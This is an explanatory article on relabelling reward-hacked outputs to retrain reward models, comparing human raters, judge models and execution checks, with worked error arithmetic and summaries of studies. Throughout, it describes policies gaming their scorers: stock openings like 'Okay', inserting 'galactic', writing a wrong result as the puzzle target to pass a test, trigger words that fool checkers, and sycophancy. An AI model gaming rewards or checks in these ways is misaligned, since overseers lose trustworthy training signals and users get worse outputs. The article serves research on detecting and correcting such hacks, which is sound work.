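# Correcting the labels on reward-hacked outputs: human raters, stronger models and execution checks compared

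## How relabelling works and who can do it

Relabelling is a way to repair the scorers that developers use to train language models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. A scorer gives each answer a number, and an update makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict what people prefer. Reward models have flaws, and over long training the policy drifts towards answers that score highly because of those flaws but are bad by the standard the developers care about. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call the answers exploited outputs or reward-hacked samples.

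To relabel, developers collect reward-hacked outputs, get corrected labels for them and retrain the reward model on the relabelled data. The relabeller, or source of the new labels, can be a paid human rater, a judge model (a language model that assesses another model's output) or an execution check (a program that runs code against tests or compares an answer with a reference).

### From labelled pairs to exploited outputs

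A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Developers swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, explain in their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The labels are mostly comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ for a prompt x depends only on the gap between their scores:

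P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, a relabeller's verdict of "bad" on a single output cannot be used as training data by itself. The output must be paired with another, normally a better response to the same prompt.

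Developers then freeze the reward model and optimise the policy against it. In one common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update raises the likelihood of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Training therefore reinforces any feature that raises a response's reward above the group's average, whether or not it makes the response better.

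Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed reward hacking in two tasks. They trained one policy to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences, and another to write short stories. Over 200 training steps, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Reward kept climbing in both runs, while quality on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for fiction.

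### Why a reward model goes stale

The reward model learned from an early policy's responses. As training proceeds, the policy's responses look less and less like them, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call such a reward model "stale". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can predict preferences well on the prompts and responses in its training set and still fail on the optimised policy's responses, some of which were rare or absent in the original data.

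Collecting more of the old kind of data does not solve this. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process may miss the best policy even with unlimited reward-model data and training, if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. The parameters that best fit early outputs then differ from those that best fit late outputs.

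Some measurements support this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, describes reward models that developers retrained batch by batch. One version was 74.2% accurate on the newest batch of comparisons once that batch was in its training data, whereas the reward models typically reached 55–60% on later batches they had not trained on, where guessing gives 50%. Part of that gap arises because the batches record different preferences. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports a cleaner case, though with image generators. The rank correlation between a frozen verifier and an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over a single training run.

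Reward models are less reliable at high scores, even before much drift sets in. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that a reward model's accuracy dropped when both responses in a comparison scored above a threshold, and kept dropping as the threshold rose. Good responses are harder to rank than mediocre ones, so staleness may not explain the whole drop. The drop still matters because optimisation pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses.

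### One refresh round

The remedy is to keep labelling as the policy changes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes gathering human labels throughout reinforcement learning and retraining the reward model 19 times after its initial training. The fresh labels were important for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks. One cycle of labelling and retraining is a refresh round.

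Developers first sample several answers to each prompt in a batch from the current policy, and the reward model scores them. They concentrate on the high-scoring answers, because a low score already discourages a bad answer and needs no correction.

Next, someone has to choose which high-scoring outputs to check, since most may be sound and each label takes time or money. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to track disagreement among verifiers and to look for outputs with unusually high reward but weak independent validation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a baseline method that uses disagreement. It samples up to 200 outputs from the current policy, forms all possible pairs from a pool that includes them, and sends for labelling the pairs on which several separately initialised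 reward models differ most. If the reward models all mis-score an exploit in the same way, this method can miss it. Baldo and colleagues instead had a large language model read 32 outputs and their scores every five training steps and name any suspicious pattern that appeared in at least two groups of responses.

The choice of which outputs to recheck can matter a great deal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained policies on programming problems using a weak check that the policy could fool, with a limited budget for a stronger check. They used the stronger check first on groups in which few responses had passed the weak one. A lone passing response scores far above its group's average, so if it is a hack, the training update reinforces it strongly. In all three runs, this order reduced hacking from about a quarter of outputs to near zero within about ten steps.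 Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left 36–52% of outputs hacked late in training. Li and colleagues corrected the rewards directly and did not retrain a reward model, so the result concerns only the choice of which outputs to check.

The relabeller then gives its verdicts, which have to come from outside the reward model. In the image-generator experiment, the researchers also tried refreshing the verifier on labels it had produced itself. Its agreement with the outside panel recovered after each refresh, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise found only limited gains from repeatedly updating a reward model on its own labels.

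Finally, the developers turn the verdicts into pairs, add these to the existing training data, retrain the reward model and resume training the policy. They keep the old pairs so that the reward model retains what it learned from them. They start the next round when they judge that the reward model has gone stale again, either on a schedule or when a warning sign appears. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes the second approach for a reasoning model. Its developers monitored whether answers grew longer without gains in task success, and recalibrated the scoring model immediately when this happened.

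Some developers remove hacked outputs or cancel their reward without retraining the scorer. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes removing confirmed hacks from the training data and flagging doubtful cases for further review. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a grading agent sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, and their logged share stayed below 2% throughout training. That figure excludes any hacks the grader missed. Retraining the scorer is also vulnerable to the relabeller's mistakes.

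### InternLM2's fast and slow paths

The best-known description of relabelling in the development of a released model is in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024). Cai, Cao and colleagues trained a reward model on up to 2.4 million comparisons, then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, using two methods to update the reward model between rounds.

The fast path targeted specific hacks. After each round, the team identified a hacking pattern and compared responses from early and late in the round to build pairs that exposed it. Cai and colleagues write that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding that pattern. The slow path aimed to make the reward model more reliable in general, especially among high-scoring responses. It paired outputs from the model before reinforcement learning with outputs from early and late in training, and professional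 human annotators marked which they preferred. Annotation took so long that each round used only the human labels available when it started, which might include none for the current policy's outputs.

Cai and colleagues do not make clear who labelled the fast-path pairs. They write that they "construct" them, and mention no annotators, judge model or program. There was probably very little conventional labelling. Once somebody has recognised a pattern as a hack, the response that displays it is the rejected one, so a single human decision labels every pair. The 20-to-100 figure is therefore weak evidence about any of the three relabellers. It concerns patterns that the team described as easy to detect, and they report no before-and-after measurement in their description of the method.

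Baldo and colleagues ran a larger and better documented test, with a worse result. They built about 15,000 new pairs using the patterns from their counselling run. In each pair, the preferred response showed none of the patterns and scored in the old reward model's top quarter, while the rejected one showed at least one pattern according to a judge model. They added these pairs to about 30,000 original ones, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it from the start. Quality again rose and then fell, and most of the patterns that emerged were different from the earlier ones.

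These two accounts are compatible. Cai and colleagues claim to have stopped particular patterns, and the new patterns in the counselling experiment suggest that its patches may have done so too, and that the policy then switched to others. If so, one round of relabelling works only for a time, and developers should expect to need more. They should also not rely on ordinary test accuracy to judge whether a round has worked, since it only went from 78.48% to 78.61% in the counselling experiment.

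### What each relabeller sees and returns

A human rater works from written instructions, reading the prompt and one or more responses in limited time. The rater may give a preference, a ranking or a verdict on a single response. Lee and colleagues, for instance, asked evaluators to rank summaries without ties, but to mark each reply in a harmlessness test separately as harmful or harmless. Raters can miss patterns that appear only across many responses. One counselling reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, but a person who reads one conversation at a time cannot know that most of the others open the same way.

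A judge model also reads a prompt, which a program assembles. Lee and colleagues' prompt contains a description of the task, optionally some worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and a final line asking for the preferred one. The program then takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescales them to sum to one. This gives a graded label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. The order of the candidates can sway the result, especially with smaller judges, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also had judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A judge can instead score a single response, say from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities.

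An execution check assesses how code behaves or whether a final answer is correct, regardless of how persuasive the surrounding text is. For software tasks, the MiniMax-M1 developers ran the policy's code in an isolated environment. They gave a positive reward if the code passed every relevant test, and a zero or negative reward if it failed to compile, crashed or failed a test. For mathematics problems, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. These checks are limited to what the tests cover and which answers the comparison can recognise.

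### False acceptance and false rejection

A relabeller can label a bad output as good, or a good one as bad. The first error is a false acceptance, which many papers call a false positive. Li and colleagues used a puzzle, Countdown-Code, in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target and write both its expression and the target into a file. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 24. The policy writes 3 × 5 + 7, which equals 22, and records the target as 22. The supplied test passes the file because the two match. A stricter program that compares the expression with the original target rejects it.

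A false rejection (a false negative in many papers) is a good output labelled bad. For example, if the stored answer to a problem is 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5, a program that compares the two as text marks the correct answer wrong. When outputs are compared in pairs, a relabeller that prefers an exploited output to a sound one makes both errors at once, accepting a bad output and rejecting a good one.

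To count such errors, experimenters need a label they treat as the truth, called the gold label. The false acceptance rate is then the share of bad outputs that the relabeller labels good, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it labels bad. Accuracy alone can mislead. If 90 outputs in 100 are good, a relabeller that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no exploits.

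### Which tasks each relabeller can handle

An execution check needs a reference answer or a set of tests, so it cannot be used for much of what people ask language models to do. The MiniMax-M1 developers used rules and tests for mathematics, logic puzzles, competitive programming and software repair. Science questions also had definite answers, but these could be phrased in so many ways that simple comparison was often wrong, so a model compared each response with the reference. Creative writing and other open-ended requests had no correct answer, so a judge model scored each response as worse than, similar to or better than a sample answer. Some tasks that lack tests can be made checkable with more effort. When programming problems came without tests, the developers had a language model write the tests, though the model's mistakes can then make the check's results wrong.

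Judge models and human raters can give a verdict on anything they can read, including code and mathematics, but the verdict may be wrong. Human raters may need professional training, as with the psychologists whose preferences went into the counselling reward model. Even trained raters may disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language-model responses, although they shared a rubric and had calibrated on it beforehand. Tasks of this kind therefore have no undisputed gold label.

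## How a relabeller's mistakes pass into the reward model

A relabeller can reject 90% of bad outputs in an ordinary test and still accept half of the exploited ones. The ordinary test includes many bad outputs that the reward model already scores low, whereas exploited outputs are bad outputs that it scores high. If the relabeller tends to miss the same faults as the reward model, its mistakes will be concentrated among the exploited outputs.

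### Errors on exploited outputs

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the reward model accepts every output that scores above some threshold. The error rate that matters for relabelling is then:

P(relabeller accepts | output bad, reward model accepted it) = P(both accept | output bad) / P(reward model accepts | output bad)

Suppose a reward model and a relabeller score the same 1,000 bad outputs, and each accepts 100 of them. The 100 that the reward model accepts are the exploited outputs. If the relabeller also accepts 50 of these, its false acceptance rate on exploited outputs is 50%, five times its rate on bad outputs in general. If the two scorers' errors were independent, the relabeller would accept only about 10 of the exploited outputs, or 10%.

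An ordinary test cannot distinguish these cases, because the relabeller accepts 10% of bad outputs in both. The test can even rank two relabellers in the wrong order. A relabeller that accepts 20% of bad outputs, but whose mistakes are independent of the reward model's, lets through about 20 of the 100 exploited outputs. One that accepts only 10% can let through 50 if its mistakes overlap with the reward model's.

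The overlap can also be written as a correlation. If each scorer accepts a share *a* of bad outputs and their errors have correlation ρ, the conditional rate is *a* + ρ(1 − *a*). If *a* is 10%, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to give the 50% in the example.

Correlations of this size do occur between judge models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The three judges were 91–93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one judge was wrong about a pair, the chance that another was also wrong was 0.64, or 7.7 times the ordinary error rate. Ten weaker judges, with an average accuracy of 63%, had a lower figure of 0.49. Overlap was lowest between a frontier judge and a weaker one, with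 a correlation of 0.07. The study included no reward model, and nobody had optimised the responses to fool a judge, so the overlap on exploited outputs could be higher or lower.

A reward model and its relabeller often have a common origin, which makes them more likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A laboratory that builds its reward model and its relabeller from one base model should therefore expect more shared errors. Human raters raise a similar problem, since the reward model may have learned the exploit from human preferences. Hiring more raters may not solve this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction, in which case checking whether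 they agree will not reveal the bias.

The conditional rate also changes during training. It is an average over the exploits the policy currently produces, so if the policy settles on a single exploit, the rate becomes the relabeller's acceptance rate for that exploit. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe one verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model generating them became stronger. They suspect that tests on fixed sets of outputs understate the errors that arise in training, but note that nobody has measured this directly.

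### How many "confirmed good" outputs are exploits

A relabeller either rejects a suspect output or accepts it as good. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 suspects are exploits, and that the relabeller accepts 50% of the exploits (the false acceptance rate) and rejects 10% of the good outputs (the false rejection rate). The relabeller then accepts 400 exploits and 180 good outputs. About 69% of the accepted outputs are exploits, only slightly below the 80% among the original suspects.

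In general, if a share q of the suspects is bad, and the relabeller has false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate b, then:

share of exploits among confirmed outputs = qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − b))

The table gives this share for a false rejection rate of 10%.

| Share of suspects that are bad | 50% false acceptance | 10% false acceptance | 2% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 31% | 8% |
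| 50% | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 12% | 3% | 0.6% |

A verdict of "good" becomes less trustworthy as developers get better at picking out suspects. False rejections matter much less here. Removing all of them in the first example would lower the share of exploits only from 69% to 67%.

The labels in the rejected pile are far more accurate. It holds 400 bad outputs and 20 good ones, so about 95% of its labels are right. But a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs, so its training also depends on which outputs are compared. If the developers match confirmed outputs with rejected ones at random, about 30% of the pairs will rank a good output above a bad one, as intended, and about 66% will rank one exploit above another. Those exploit pairs train the reward model to prefer exploits that fool the relabeller over exploits that don't. They don't teach it how either kind compares with a sound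 response.

Developers can avoid this by pairing rejected outputs with responses from a more reliable source and leaving the confirmed pile out of the training data. Baldo and colleagues did something similar by requiring preferred counselling replies to show none of the known patterns. But excluding the confirmed pile leaves its 400 exploits uncorrected.

### Random flips weaken the signal

Suppose that a relabeller flips each preference label with probability e, whatever the responses contain. If the better response in a pair would win with probability p under correct labelling, the relabeller records it as the winner with probability:

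p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term covers correct records of a win, and the second covers losses that the relabeller recorded as wins. Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

When the relabeller's error rate e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the preference moves towards an even split but keeps its direction. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they favour the worse response.

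In an earlier example, a lead of 2 points gave the better response a winning probability of about 0.88. If 20% of labels are flipped, that falls to about 0.73, and a reward model fitted to the pair learns a lead of about 1 point. The recorded winning probability can't exceed 1 − e, which is 0.8 here, so the learned lead can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, however large the true lead is. Since larger leads shrink by more, a single set of scores may no longer fit all the pairs exactly.

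Developers can make up for random flips by collecting more data. At a flip rate of e, they need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to detect the same preference in nearly even pairs. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Experiments broadly support this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.757 on RewardBench when half of its training labels were arbitrary. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested a theory of how results improve with more comparisons, using 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The results still followed the predicted trend, though slightly less closely. Those labels were drawn at random under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the mistakes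 fell mostly on pairs of outputs with similar scores, where they do the least harm.

The same factor appears when a fallible check supplies the reward instead of a reward model. The check's errors multiply the training signal by J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate), which equals 1 − 2e when both rates are e. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), bad outputs disappear over training when J is positive and become dominant when it is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, even though J is still positive at that rate and the formula predicts only slower learning.

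### Errors tied to one exploit can teach it

Relabellers' mistakes are rarely this random. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow some feature of the response, such as a certain word or layout. A policy can learn to write responses with the feature that triggers a systematic error, whereas random errors give it nothing to learn.

Suppose a relabeller labels 1,000 pairs. In 900 ordinary pairs, it makes mistakes 5% of the time. The other 100 pairs set one particular exploit against a sound response, and there it prefers the exploit 70% of the time. That gives 45 + 70 = 115 mistakes, an average error rate of 11.5%. If those mistakes were spread at random, a reward model fitted to the 100 exploit pairs would score the sound response about 2 points above the exploit. Because the mistakes are concentrated in those pairs, the reward model instead scores the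 exploit about 0.85 points higher (ln(0.7/0.3)), and more labels from the same relabeller would reinforce this error.

Averages over several exploits can also hide this. Suppose a relabeller accepts 50% of hacked responses and rejects 10% of sound ones, so J is 0.4. Each exploit might have an even chance of passing, in which case the labels still favour sound responses overall. But the same average might mean that one exploit always passes and another never does. The first then passes more often than sound responses, which pass 90% of the time, so its own J is −0.1. Retraining on these labels rewards the first exploit and suppresses the second. As the policy moves to the first exploit, the relabeller's false acceptance rate rises from 50% towards 100%.

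An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, supports this distinction. The researchers trained policies on arithmetic problems with a checker modified to accept wrong answers containing a trigger word. With the trigger "python", the policy solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. With "Certainly" as an opening word, the share levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. Whether a policy exploited a trigger depended on how often it already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so. These checkers rewarded the policy directly, whereas a reward model trained on relabelled pairs might learn a trigger less precisely or extend it to similar responses.

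*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which a bias in the labels becomes a bias in the reward model's scores. The paper studies sycophancy, defined as agreement with a user's false belief, but the derivation holds for any feature that a response either has or lacks. Only mixed pairs, in which one response has the feature and the other does not, can raise or lower the feature's score. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model favours the feature on average exactly when the mean of the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) over the mixed pairs is positive, where p is the probability that raters prefer the response with the feature.

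This refines the one-half threshold, because a feature can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose that raters prefer the exploit with probability 0.6 in nine kinds of mixed pair and 0.01 in a tenth, all equally common. The exploit wins 54% of the time, but its mean log-odds are about −0.09 because raters almost always reject the crude version in the tenth kind. This lower average gives little protection against a strongly optimised policy, which can drop the crude version and produce the nine that score well.

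Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then drew several responses from a policy and kept the one that scored best. As they increased the number of draws, the chosen response was sycophantic more often on the prompts where scores favoured agreement and less often on the rest. The experiment shows how a bias in scores affects which responses are chosen, but they did not trace the bias to particular labels.

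Some systematic errors do little damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that shifting the training labels systematically hardly changed the reward model's benchmark scores, presumably because a uniform shift favours no kind of response. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a less artificial case, in which incomplete program tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points but performance on unseen tasks stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. Nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, but these were concentrated on particular tasks. An error confined to certain prompts gives the policy less to exploit than one that rewards the same phrase on every prompt.

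### Filters for noisy labels can keep the worst mistakes

Many of the automatic methods developers might use to clean the new labels before retraining assume that mistakes are random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for example, includes a test of reward modelling on labels flipped at random, at rates from 10% to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls it an open challenge to learn from noise that varies with the prompt and responses.

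*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests a label-cleaning method called RIME on simulated walking and running robots. RIME trusts labels that match the current reward model's predictions, and can flip those that strongly disagree. One condition placed mistakes where the reward model already leaned towards the wrong answer, so that the wrong labels would differ little from its predictions. This is close to a case where a relabeller and a reward model make the same mistakes.

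The effect of targeted mistakes varied by robot. With 40% of labels wrong, the simulated cheetah earned an average return of 26 with targeted mistakes and 309 with random ones. With 30% wrong, a four-legged robot earned 85 with targeted mistakes and 313 with random ones. But a two-legged walker did better with targeted mistakes at every noise level. Each figure is an average of only five runs with wide variation, and nobody has shown that the pattern carries over to language models.

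RIME's rule also filters out correct labels when it is used for relabelling. The old reward model scored the exploited outputs highly, so the correct labels conflict strongly with its scores. A filter that relies on those scores would tend to remove the corrections and keep the mistakes that the relabeller shares with the old model.

Outside information can help. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, trained reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They automatically labelled a step correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer, so a faulty step was labelled correct whenever a continuation repaired the fault. They used a judge model to find these repairs and stopped counting those continuations as successes. They then retrained the reward model repeatedly, replacing labels that differed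 sharply from its scores.

Average F1, a measure that combines performance on faulty and correct solutions, rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the judge's corrections, and to 57.4 when repeated retraining was added. The second gain shows that a reward model's own scores can help clean labels. Xie and colleagues attribute it to how little noise remained after the judge's corrections, which may well not be true of a batch of exploited outputs. They tested the resulting reward model on finding errors and choosing between answers, but did not train a policy against it.

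### Four rounds with labels taken as error-free

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four refresh rounds in which the relabeller's labels were correct by definition. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied these gold labels in place of human raters. The reward models in training had 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round used new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.

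They compared several ways of using the data. Concatenating the pairs from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the newest pairs or a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the concatenated set was about four times as large as the newest batch. With the smaller reward models, averaging the models from different rounds did not work as well as concatenation, though some ways of combining the larger models came close.

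Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued training from the previous round could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, in which the trained reward model's scores keep rising while gold scores fall. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Repeated rounds helped. After one round, a policy that moved far from its starting point eventually earned negative gold scores. When the policy was restarted each round, its fourth-round scores stayed positive over the same range. But improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every method. The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes, so even a perfect relabeller may leave a small reward model with exploitable flaws after four rounds.

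The design also rules out the errors that matter most in practice, bad outputs that the relabeller scores highly, because an output counts as bad only if the gold model scores it low. Wolf and colleagues could not observe a policy finding bad responses that both scorers rate highly, or find out whether the gold model's preferences still matched people's on heavily optimised responses. They also could not test whether concatenation remains the best choice when labels are wrong. It would keep every earlier mistake in the training data, although it might also dilute mistakes confined to one round.

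In their experiment, the gap between the trained reward model and the gold model narrowed from round to round because the reward model was really improving. With a fallible relabeller, the same gap could narrow because the reward model is learning the relabeller's mistakes. To tell which is happening, developers need to check a sample of the policy's latest high-scoring outputs against a standard that wasn't used in the relabelling.

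## Which exploited outputs human raters catch

Developers often use human judgement to check other relabellers, but human raters make mistakes too. They are better at noticing faults that are obvious on reading, such as repetition, than faults they can find only by checking, such as a wrong step in a proof. How many exploited outputs they catch also depends on who the raters are and how developers organise their work.

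### How developers organise rating

Some raters are crowd workers, whom developers recruit online for short tasks, often without training. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who met only minimal requirements. The researchers asked workers to explain each label, threw out poor work and reassigned the examples until each had labels from three people.

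Contractors work for a developer for longer and often have relevant experience. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, drew theirs from the pool that rated answers for training ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes to review a piece of code. They could run the code, consult reference manuals or decline the task. When they compared reviews instead of writing them, more experienced colleagues rechecked a random sample of their work, typically about 14%.

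For harder material, developers turn to domain experts. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges to grade more than 5,000 mathematical proofs written by language models. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave reasons, and they had the official solution to refer to where one existed. They could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain.

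The judges' guidelines defined how many omissions and small slips a correct proof could contain. Four judges first graded about 300 proofs to find gaps in the guidelines, and around 35% of these proofs received grades from two judges. Over the whole project, about 10% of proofs received a second grade, and a coordinator reviewed the disagreements. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer guidelines would not have prevented them.

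### Exploits visible on reading

Human raters can spot padding, repetition, stock phrases and flattery from the text alone. But they may still reward these features unless someone warns them, since a padded answer can look thorough and praise is pleasant to read.

A warning replaces a general question about quality with a specific one, which raters tend to answer more consistently. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors assess written reviews of faulty code, the contractors agreed more often on whether a review mentioned a particular known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Warnings work less well for sycophancy. Raters can easily spot effusive praise, but they can spot agreement with a user's false belief only if they know it is false.

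In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), human raters exposed an exploit that a judge model had missed. One copy of a language model revised an essay while another copy scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The researchers started with 23 personal essays by college applicants and ran five rounds of revision. This was not reinforcement learning, because neither copy's parameters changed, but the first copy was still revising to raise its score.

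The human raters were 23 freelancers, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. They first took a trial with essays of known quality. Three of them then scored each draft using the same rubric as the judge model, and no rater saw two drafts from the same series.

When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only for grammar and punctuation did the judge's and human scores both keep rising. For depth of ideas, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one round or dropped in later rounds. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but human scores rose in the later rounds too.

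Human scores were the gold label here, so the experiment cannot measure how accurate the raters were. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one draft at a time gave similar scores, so a human reader was not essential. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear only when the writer and judge had seen the same number of earlier drafts. The raters may therefore have done better only because they had not seen the earlier drafts. Nobody had optimised the essays for these raters' approval. That would be a harder test, and the results of such tests are disputed.

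### Mistakes in ordinary human labels

Many labels are wrong even when raters have all the information they need. Nahum and colleagues examined four datasets in which each example has two texts and a label for whether the second is factually consistent with the first. They had four language models, each with four prompts, relabel 160 examples from each dataset. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two team members independently judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed the cases they disagreed on.

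The table gives the share of original labels that turned out to be wrong. The last column is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the full dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Wrong labels in sample | Lower bound for full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarisation | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 6.2% | 3.0% |

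The true rates could well be higher, because the team accepted every original label that matched the models' answer, so any mistake the original raters and the models shared went uncorrected. The design also favours the models, because there are only two possible labels and every correction changes a label to the one the models gave. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83 on the corrected labels, but rechecking all the examples might have revealed shared mistakes, and correcting those would have lowered it.

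Nahum and colleagues also measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The crowd workers' kappa was only 0.07 across 400 examples, and about zero on the examples where the models disputed the original label. On those disputed examples, the two experts reached 0.49 before they discussed them. Discussion raised this to 0.85, but that doesn't prove their final labels were right, since one expert may have talked the other into a mistake.

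The crowd workers had no specialised training, and those who labelled more examples did better work. Nahum and colleagues note that selected or trained workers may produce more reliable labels. Their result is a reason not to give exploited outputs to untrained raters, but it is weaker evidence about contractors like those who rated answers for ChatGPT.

### Faults that need checking

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They gave these contractors access to a model critic and asked them to make sure it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code without help.

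The unaided contractors caught far fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to review code. The researchers call the difference substantial but don't give the contractors' detection rate in the text. They had removed some bugs that a model could easily catch, which should, if anything, have favoured the contractors. But people had written these bugs, and a policy's own exploits might be easier or harder to find.

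In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder. By sampling many solutions from the model, McAleese and colleagues could assemble sets of pairs that the contractors struggled to tell apart, without any training against human raters. A policy that makes enough attempts at a hard problem will produce some wrong solutions that look right.

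Experts do fairly well on proofs. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5%. About 57% of the proofs were faulty, so if the judges' only mistakes were missed flaws, each judge accepted roughly 9% of the faulty proofs. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also had help from a model's list of possible problems.

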